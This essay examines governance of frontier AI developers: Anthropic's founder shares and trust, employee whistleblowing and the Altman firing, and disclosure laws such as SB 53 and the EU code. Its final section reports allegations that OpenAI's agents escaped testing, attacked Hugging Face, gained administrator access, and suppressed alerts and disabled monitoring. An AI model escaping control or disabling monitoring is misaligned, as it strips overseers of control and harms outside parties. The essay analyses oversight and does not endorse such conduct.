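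Selling more stock to the public does not dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%, and Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of their own shares and still have a say over that vote.

Anthropic's founders originally planned to give someone else the final say. In 2023 they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no stake in the company, to choose most of the board. The first confidential draft of the prospectus contained no founder share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic added it in a later draft.

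Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, TIME reported in May 2024, and trustees now elect their own successors. One of the original five was Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. In October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
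- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Mowshowitz considers the trustees a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. None of them has made a career of testing or aligning AI models, so they would need advice on technical questions, quite possibly from Anthropic.

The trustees do not run the company or set its strategy, but they have a right to advance notice of certain actions. The pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, under the company's charter before the listing, these actions included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic would therefore have to notify the trust before handing such a model's weights to another company, but the trustees would learn of a theft only if managers or directors told them.

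### Replacing a director

If the trustees decide that a director they chose has stopped asking hard questions, they can replace that director without the consent of Founder LLC, the employees or the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. But they could replace their directors until all four, a majority of the seven-member board, were willing to vote him out.

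This power may have limits that outsiders can't see. Before the listing, loops found that the charter referred to a voting agreement Anthropic had not published, and thought the agreement might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

So far the trustees have been slow to use their power. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, writes that their appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined, and lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps resigned. The seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust still lacked a majority because it had not filled the seat for more than four months, while the company was preparing one of the largest share sales in history.

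### Changing the trust's powers

Taking away the trust's right to choose directors is much harder. To amend its charter, a Delaware company ordinarily needs a board proposal and a majority of the shareholders' votes. If the change would harm the special rights of one class of stock, the holders of that class must also approve it in a separate vote.

At Anthropic, the trust could therefore block an ordinary amendment in two ways, through the four directors it elects and as the only holder of Class T. Founder LLC would also have to agree, because a majority of the general vote is impossible without its 50.1%. Public shareholders would not need to consent unless the charter set a higher threshold. The charter was similarly strict before the listing. According to loops, it required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes to turn Class T into ordinary stock.

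That is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, unless the company's documents give them another way to do so without the trust's consent. Before the prospectus appeared, loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the new Class E stock, which gives employees a vote on specified protections. That vote would be the obvious way for them to consent.

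If Mowshowitz is right, neither the founders nor the employees can remove the trust's powers alone. The need for employees' consent is a real obstacle when they distrust the founders, but a weak one in the kind of dispute for which the trust exists. If the trust's directors wanted to hold back a model for three months and the founders thought the delay pointless, many employees would have reasons to side with the founders, because they own stock that would fall in value and work for the founders every day. A rule requiring the consent of 85% of employees would then protect the trust far better than one requiring half.

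### Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Ritter also found that since 1980, technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. This is some evidence that founders with secure control run good businesses, but it may equally mean that investors accept such terms only from founders whose businesses already look strong.

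Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, so he can elect every director by himself. The board's audit and risk oversight committee is responsible for cybersecurity, which would include the theft of weights, but this is narrower than deciding whether a model is safe. Meta's record also weakens the case for trusting founders' judgment of risk. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, The Straits Times reports, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the subject at annual meetings.

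SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 in a way that concentrated power in its chief executive, Elon Musk. Musk has no group he must persuade, whereas at Anthropic four founders have to agree before they can use their majority, which gives a worried founder a chance to persuade the other three. Many boards ask their audit committee to oversee cybersecurity, but it is unclear whether any committee of SpaceX's board is responsible for the safety of xAI's models.

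Alphabet, Google's parent company, separates AI expertise from voting control. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, runs Google DeepMind but has no comparable power. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more legal independence, and Google ended those talks in 2021. The argument that builders should have control would support giving it to Hassabis, but he answers to managers and directors who also have to think about search, advertising, cloud computing and YouTube.

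Alphabet's audit and compliance committee oversees data security. In 2024 a shareholder proposed adding AI to the committee's charter, but the board opposed the proposal and it failed. Google, Meta and xAI have since signed the White House commitment, so each has promised to have a board committee review reports on its controls over AI.

### Do founders hold a team together?

All seven of Anthropic's founders are still there, more than five years after they left OpenAI to start it. Of the 11 people usually counted as OpenAI's founders, only Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba remained at the end of 2024. Two of the others, John Schulman and Durk Kingma, had joined Anthropic that year.

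OpenAI is older, which explains part of the difference in founder retention, but about half of its founders had left within its first five years. The founding groups also differed from the start. Musk, for example, was mainly a funder of OpenAI. Anthropic's seven founders had already left another company together, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings, so their decisions to stay are hardly seven independent pieces of evidence.

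A bigger problem for the argument is that Anthropic's leaders had already stayed for five years without extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which first described the plan in August 2026, noted that the leaders had never had such votes. They also had a financial reason to stay, since investors' valuation of the company rose from $61.5 billion to $350 billion between March and November 2025 alone.

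xAI points the other way. Musk controlled it firmly, and at least half of its 12 founders had left by February 2026.

The better evidence is about researchers who follow leaders they trust. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month and now leads its alignment research. But his complaint was about priorities, so he might have been just as willing to work for a company whose founders had one vote per share, and Anthropic was such a company in 2024.

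### Who tells the founders they are wrong?

One objection to founder control is that founders profit from the risks they judge. Based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of Anthropic's seven founders had shares and stock awards worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Giving away 80% would leave each with about $4 billion. Supporters can fairly reply that someone with $4 billion doesn't need the money from the next product launch, and that outside directors and trustees make mistakes too.

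Founders whom shareholders can't outvote still face commercial pressure, because their companies have to pay suppliers. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Almost $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford a delay of some months, but not many long ones.

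Founders also have considerable influence over what the other directors hear. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president, chairs its board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do the nominating, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and the trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic. The audit and pay committees consist only of independent directors, and the lead independent director is Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, one of the trust's choices. Independent directors can question the founders and demand records, but they have to know what to ask for.

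Anthropic has planned most carefully for succession. A founder who quits, dies or sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust would keep its right to choose most of the board, and Class A shareholders would elect the rest.

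These rules still allow control to become very concentrated first. If four founders left and nobody replaced them, two of the remaining three could direct 50.1% of the general vote. The trustees would become the most powerful group at Anthropic only after most of the founders had left, taking with them much of the knowledge that had justified founder control.

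## The case for relying on employees as a check

Founders need employees to build models, so employees have power even at Anthropic, where the founders control general shareholder votes and the separate class of shares for employees carries a vote on only a few matters. An engineer who runs a safety test usually sees the result before any manager does. She can refuse to work on a release, warn the board or the public, or resign, which directors cannot prevent.

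In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), thirteen current and former employees of AI companies argue that the companies know far more about the dangers of their systems than they are required to disclose. They write that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

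### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The warnings behind OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 came from its own staff. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, testified in 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence to show directors a "consistent pattern of lying" by Sam Altman, RTÉ reports. Helen Toner, another director, called Sutskever's approach to her a starting point for Altman's dismissal, according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. Toner told a podcast in 2024 that two executives had also come to the board in October 2023 with screenshots of what they described as Altman's lying and manipulation, Gizmodo reports.

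In the same interview, Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter rather than from Altman (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

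The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI internally treated the launch as a modest research preview and had offered the underlying model to developers since March. The complaint about safety processes is more serious, because directors with wrong information about a safety check cannot judge whether it works. Altman testified in 2026, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

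On Friday 17 November, directors Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, from the board. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that the directors then heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup".

By Monday, staff were signing a letter in which they threatened to move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs in a new unit under Altman and Brockman. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reported about 500 signatures and quoted the letter as calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Fan and Nguyen's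 lower figure may come from earlier in the day. Sutskever also signed, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal.

The employees had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at an $86 billion valuation, and Fortune considered the deal almost certain to fail without Altman. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, or perhaps more. Split equally among 770 people, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, though holdings were surely unequal and other investors could sell too.

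OpenAI reinstated Altman late on Tuesday, and the share sale was again expected to go ahead. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

In December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, not to worries about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without warning the people most affected, and had not expected to destabilize the company.

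Altman then rejoined the board. Toner and McCauley replied that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

### What employees did with their power

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without the people who understood its models. In that sense the employees had more power than the board. They used it to remove most of the board, which was responsible for overseeing the company, and to bring back a chief executive some of their senior colleagues had complained about.

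The number of signatures is poor evidence of what staff thought of Altman's dismissal. Wccftech reports that some employees felt pressured to sign and that few wanted to work for Microsoft, whose offer was only verbal. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes an employee who told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. Employees who expected Altman to win also had a reason not to be among the 23 who didn't sign.

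Employees acted partly out of greed and fear, but they also had fair grounds to doubt the directors' judgment. They had just lost a popular leader, and the board had explained almost nothing beyond a sentence about Altman's lack of candour. Had the board shared even two or three of Toner's examples that weekend, some of the staff might have hesitated.

Employees probably could not repeat the revolt on behalf of safety. In November 2023 nearly all of them wanted Sam Altman reinstated, Microsoft had offered to hire them all, and OpenAI could not have carried on without the 747 who threatened to leave. It did not depend on Sutskever and Jan Leike in the same way. When they resigned six months later, OpenAI disbanded the safety team they had led and moved some of its members to other teams, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Leike said that managers had never intended to give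 the team the resources they had promised it.

Even a small group of employees could stop a release if the company needed their consent. Suppose only two people at a developer can interpret a test for dangerous biological knowledge, and no model may launch without their signatures. If they refuse to sign, managers must wait, persuade them or openly break their own rule. Without the rule, managers can ask someone less qualified to interpret the results.

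### The exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements barred many former employees from ever criticizing the company or even acknowledging that the agreements existed, according to a Vox article by Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison. The terms became public in May 2024. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, it was probably worth millions of dollars.

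Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left in 2023, said he had signed his agreement only to keep his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety, gave up his equity so he could speak freely. Hetzner cites the agreements as a main reason so few others had spoken out.

Piper then reported on leaked documents showing that some departing employees had seven days to sign, and that a clause put their equity at risk if they did not sign a release within 60 days, according to a copy of the article on the website North County Cruisers. OpenAI also threatened to exclude people from future share sales, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Shares in a private company have no public market, so exclusion could make a stake worthless in practice even if the former employee kept the shares.

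Altman apologized, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. But Business Insider reported that the leaked papers included incorporation documents from April 2023 with his signature. Either he knew about the clause or he signed the papers without noticing it, and both possibilities should worry a board that relies on its chief executive for information.

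On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. It promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing clauses, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore describes the release as covering a majority of past employees. Former employees and a reporter brought about the change within roughly a week, but only because someone was willing to give up a fortune.

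### A right to warn

Hilton and Kokotajlo were among the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter on 4 June 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name.

The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by taking away vested equity.
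- They would set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- They would let employees raise concerns openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

A company might fairly object to the last principle, since an employee could wrongly judge that the other routes had failed, and a disclosure about weak security might help a thief. The signatories accept part of this objection and agree that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They ask for more than ordinary whistleblower protection because it mostly covers reports of illegal acts, and much of what worries them was legal.

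### How a warning can reach the board now

When the letter appeared, OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline for all employees and contractors, which it had announced that March along with the results of the WilmerHale review. The company did not say in the announcement who would read the reports. If managers read them first, those managers still decide what the directors hear. An employee can also write to directors directly, as the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner did about OpenAI's security, but then gives up anonymity.

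California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects certain employees who report dangers at frontier developers, and it requires the larger developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. The law defines frontier developers by the computing power they use in training.

| | Protected report | Anonymous internal channel |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the duty | All frontier developers | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
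| Who may report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The same employees |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Good faith |
| Who receives the report | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The company, which must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter |

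An employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules on safety and transparency. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that, in a single incident, a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage, not counting any fall in the company's share price. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

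Some failures to protect weights would qualify. Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights and then follow those practices. A security engineer who finds that her company has stopped following its published practices can therefore report a breach without showing that anyone might die. A safety researcher whose team has lost its best people would find it harder, because resignations are not in themselves a breach. The researcher would have to show that the company had skipped a promised test or created a danger on the scale the law describes.

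The anonymous channel lets a warning bypass most of the managers who might stop it. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation. If the report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, though the law doesn't expressly forbid it to. The exception is sensible after McDonald's, where harassment complaints went to a department whose head was among the accused. A quarterly summary may reach directors three months too late to stop a thief, so an urgent warning still depends on someone contacting them directly.

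An employee punished for reporting can sue. If she was dismissed and shows that her report contributed, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from reporting.

The protection is narrow in other ways. An engineer on a product team who finds a problem is probably not a covered employee, though an older California statute protects employees in general when they report violations of the law. Neither set of special rules covers a warning to a newspaper. Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights, but thinks the law as a whole falls short on whistleblowers.

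### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of rival companies can also act together. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

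A copy of the list from the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories include Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). OpenAI endorsed the request as a company (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

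Because the companies' leaders agreed with it, the statement is weak evidence that employees can restrain their own employer. It does show that staff at rival companies can state a shared position on competition, which no single board can do anything about. In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also addressed competition in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), but they called on the companies themselves to work together.

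Earlier in 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own managers to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. A letter like this is closer to a check, because managers who ignore it may have to find other people to do the work.

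### Money, resignations and secrecy

Employees who own shares have many of the same incentives as founders. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). In an Economist article that Hetzner quotes, Toner and McCauley concluded from their time on OpenAI's board that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

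The objection that owning shares discourages employees from speaking up is stronger for some warnings than for others. Stolen weights could hurt the share price, so an employee with shares has good reason to tell managers about weak security, though less reason to tell the public. A warning that delays a launch would cost her money straight away, while most of the benefit would go to other people. A stock market listing makes it a little easier for former employees to speak up, because those who can sell their shares on Nasdaq no longer need the company to let them into a private sale. Current employees still have a reason to keep quiet, because they could lose pay they have yet to earn.

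Resignations also weaken employees' ability to act as a check, because the people who object most strongly are the most likely to leave. Those who remain may be more comfortable with the risks or more afraid to speak. Leike's move to Anthropic may have been good for safety research in general, but it left OpenAI with one fewer internal critic.

Employees who leave can still be a useful check. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of betraying its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2025). They could describe what OpenAI had promised them when they joined. But they were less well placed than current employees to know what its latest model could do, and that kind of knowledge goes out of date within months.

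Secrecy limits both groups, though companies need some of it because publicly describing a security weakness would invite theft. California law overrides confidentiality agreements for protected reports but keeps the reports out of public records. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary, but the information in it must be anonymized and combined, so the public might learn that employees had sent in a dozen warnings but not which companies they concerned.

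## The case for disclosure and inspection required by law

Employees can choose to keep quiet, and founders and directors can choose what to publish. So supporters of legal oversight want the state to make developers disclose certain facts, and someone outside the company to have the power to check them.

### Who bears the loss

A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting its weights, even if its directors are honest and well informed. Suppose a criminal group copies a model that is good at hacking and uses it to shut down a hospital network. The developer's shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The patients had no say in how much the developer spent on security, and they may struggle to get compensation. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate"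 could not cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Companies can make promises to the public without a law, as six did at the White House in September 2026, but they can also drop them. OpenAI opposed Californian legislation in 2024, then asked the state for tougher rules after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It could return to its earlier position.

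### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the act covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

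These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and what they do when a model becomes dangerous. It must also describe how they secure unreleased weights against both insiders and outsiders, and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow the rules. Before releasing a new model, they must publish the results of their risk assessments. Every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

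The company decides what goes into its framework, and the law requires the company to follow it. A developer could publish a weak security plan and comply with it fully. It can also weaken a strong plan, but it must publish the new version within 30 days and give its reasons.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unauthorized access to weights, or copying of them, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept it for study, the developer would probably not have to file an incident report, although the theft might show that the developer had broken its own security plan.

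The attack on Hugging Face may have fallen outside the definition too, since nobody was hurt. OpenAI's own request to California suggests a gap of this kind. The company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, to catch conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and members of the public cannot sue over a missing or false report. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, or $1 million roughly every 16 minutes. Bad publicity, or an investigation that delays a launch, would cost a company of that size far more than the fine.

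### New York, Illinois and California's laws on auditors

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. It follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to supervise them. Penalties can reach $3 million for a repeated violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, is due to add yearly independent audits from 2028.

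An audit requirement would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which leaves the state relying mostly on what companies report about themselves. An earlier California bill included a section on outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, its successor, left that section out. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, expected audits to return under the next governor.

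They partly returned in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California does not yet have a general rule requiring frontier developers to hire an auditor.

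A registry makes it easier to see which evaluators work for which companies, but companies usually still pay their own evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, describes this as a possible conflict of interest. Companies' financial auditors have the same problem.

### The European Union

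The EU's AI Act goes further than SB 53 because it gives a regulator the power to inspect. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

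A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act still binds companies that don't sign. A signatory must state which attackers, including insiders, its defences are meant to stop, and then build defences that meet that goal. The measures include encrypting unreleased weights, restricting who can access them and running background checks on those people. If someone copies the weights in a serious breach, the company must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning of it, even if nobody was injured.

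The code's commitment on responsibility also deals directly with the board's job. A signatory must give oversight of serious risks to a committee of its supervisory board or another suitable independent body. It must make separate people responsible for managing the risks and for checking that the controls work, much as Schuett proposes with his internal auditors. It must also give all of them enough staff, money and information.

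The table compares the main rules. Most of the entries on staff concern the warnings they might give or the security risks they might pose, rather than the knowledge the company might lose if they left.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | EU code of practice | US securities law, for listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Publish and follow a plan to secure unreleased weights; report a theft that causes death or injury | Similar plans; New York wants incident reports within 72 hours | Set and meet a security goal; report a serious breach within five days | Report a material theft within four business days of judging it material |
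| Internal governance | Publish and follow governance practices | Similar; Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028 | Assign oversight to a board committee or independent body | Describe how the board oversees cyber risk |
| Safety know-how | No specific duty | No specific duty | Use qualified evaluators and give them enough time and computing power | No specific duty |
| Staff | Protect certain employees who report dangers | No retention figure | Tell staff how to report concerns; screen those with access to weights | Give headcount, and other measures if material |

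The EU code comes closest to covering know-how, because it requires the people who test a model to have suitable expertise. If a testing team lost its most experienced members, the company would have to show that their replacements were qualified, but even qualified replacements might misread the old tests.

SB 53 might catch the same loss indirectly. If the company had promised a particular test in its framework and no longer had anyone who could run it, skipping the test would be a breach. An outsider would find it much harder to detect a badly run test than a skipped one.

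### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought it under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules require a listed company to describe in its annual report how the board oversees cyber risk, which committee is responsible, and how that committee learns about threats. Had these rules applied in 2019 and 2020, SolarWinds would have had to describe its board's oversight during a period when the full board never discussed cyber risk. The requirement applies to annual reports but not to a prospectus, so Anthropic's first description should appear in early 2027.

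The same rules require a company to announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, and the US attorney general can postpone the announcement if it would endanger national security or public safety. The theft of a leading model would very likely be material. But because the test is importance to investors, materiality would be less clear if a theft endangered many members of the public without affecting the developer's sales.

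Securities law requires much less disclosure about researchers. Since 2020 the SEC has required companies to describe their "human capital" where material, including the number of employees and any measures, such as retention, that managers use to run the business. It chose not to require a turnover figure, so a developer can report thousands of employees and fierce competition for talent without disclosing how many of its safety researchers left that year.

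These duties may shrink. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of the agency's main disclosure rules to cut requirements that produce information investors don't need.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, while SpaceX's devoted 38 of more than 250. Anthropic warns that governments, government-backed hackers or its own insiders could gain access to its models and other secrets. CBS News highlights the risks that spies could take jobs at the company under false identities and that outsiders could pressure employees to hand over data. Anthropic also tells investors that it might fail to keep key staff.

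Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, and warned that it might halt development again, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*. An investor learns from this that managers thought the existing defences were too weak for the next model. The article does not mention whether the board asked for the delay, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

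The rules on risk factors do not require numbers, and the coverage of these warnings reports none for theft or staff losses. A reader would want to know how many people can copy the weights, how many job applicants turned out to be using false identities, and what share of the safety researchers employed in 2024 are still there. Lawyers have good reasons to leave such figures out, because a precise number could help an attacker or a recruiter, and an error could lead to a lawsuit.

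That threat of a lawsuit gives the prospectus its force. The cover of Anthropic's filing states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents, so enforcement falls to investors. If a prospectus contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, they can sue the company and its directors, and a director generally escapes liability only by showing that he or she investigated with reasonable care. This is much stricter than the duty of oversight, under which a shareholder has to prove bad faith. It gives directors a strong reason to check what the company has written about its security, but only if those statements are specific enough to be false.

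### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The claims below are allegations, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on them.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. It also alleges that, for weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack,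 days later. If so, even a diligent director could not have found out sooner by asking managers, because the managers did not know.

OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one incident, according to the complaint, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Someone with such access may be able to reach the weights or switch off the logs, but the state does not allege in its summary of the incident that anything was copied. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also points to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

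The state blames an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, and it claims that OpenAI broke its own policies. Blaming the culture comes close to blaming the board, since directors choose the chief executive and approve the company's priorities. But the complaint's opening summary faults "OpenAI" as a whole without mentioning the directors or the safety and security committee, and no director is a defendant. The committee is part of the Foundation, which the state is also suing, so the state could later ask what the committee knew about the tests.

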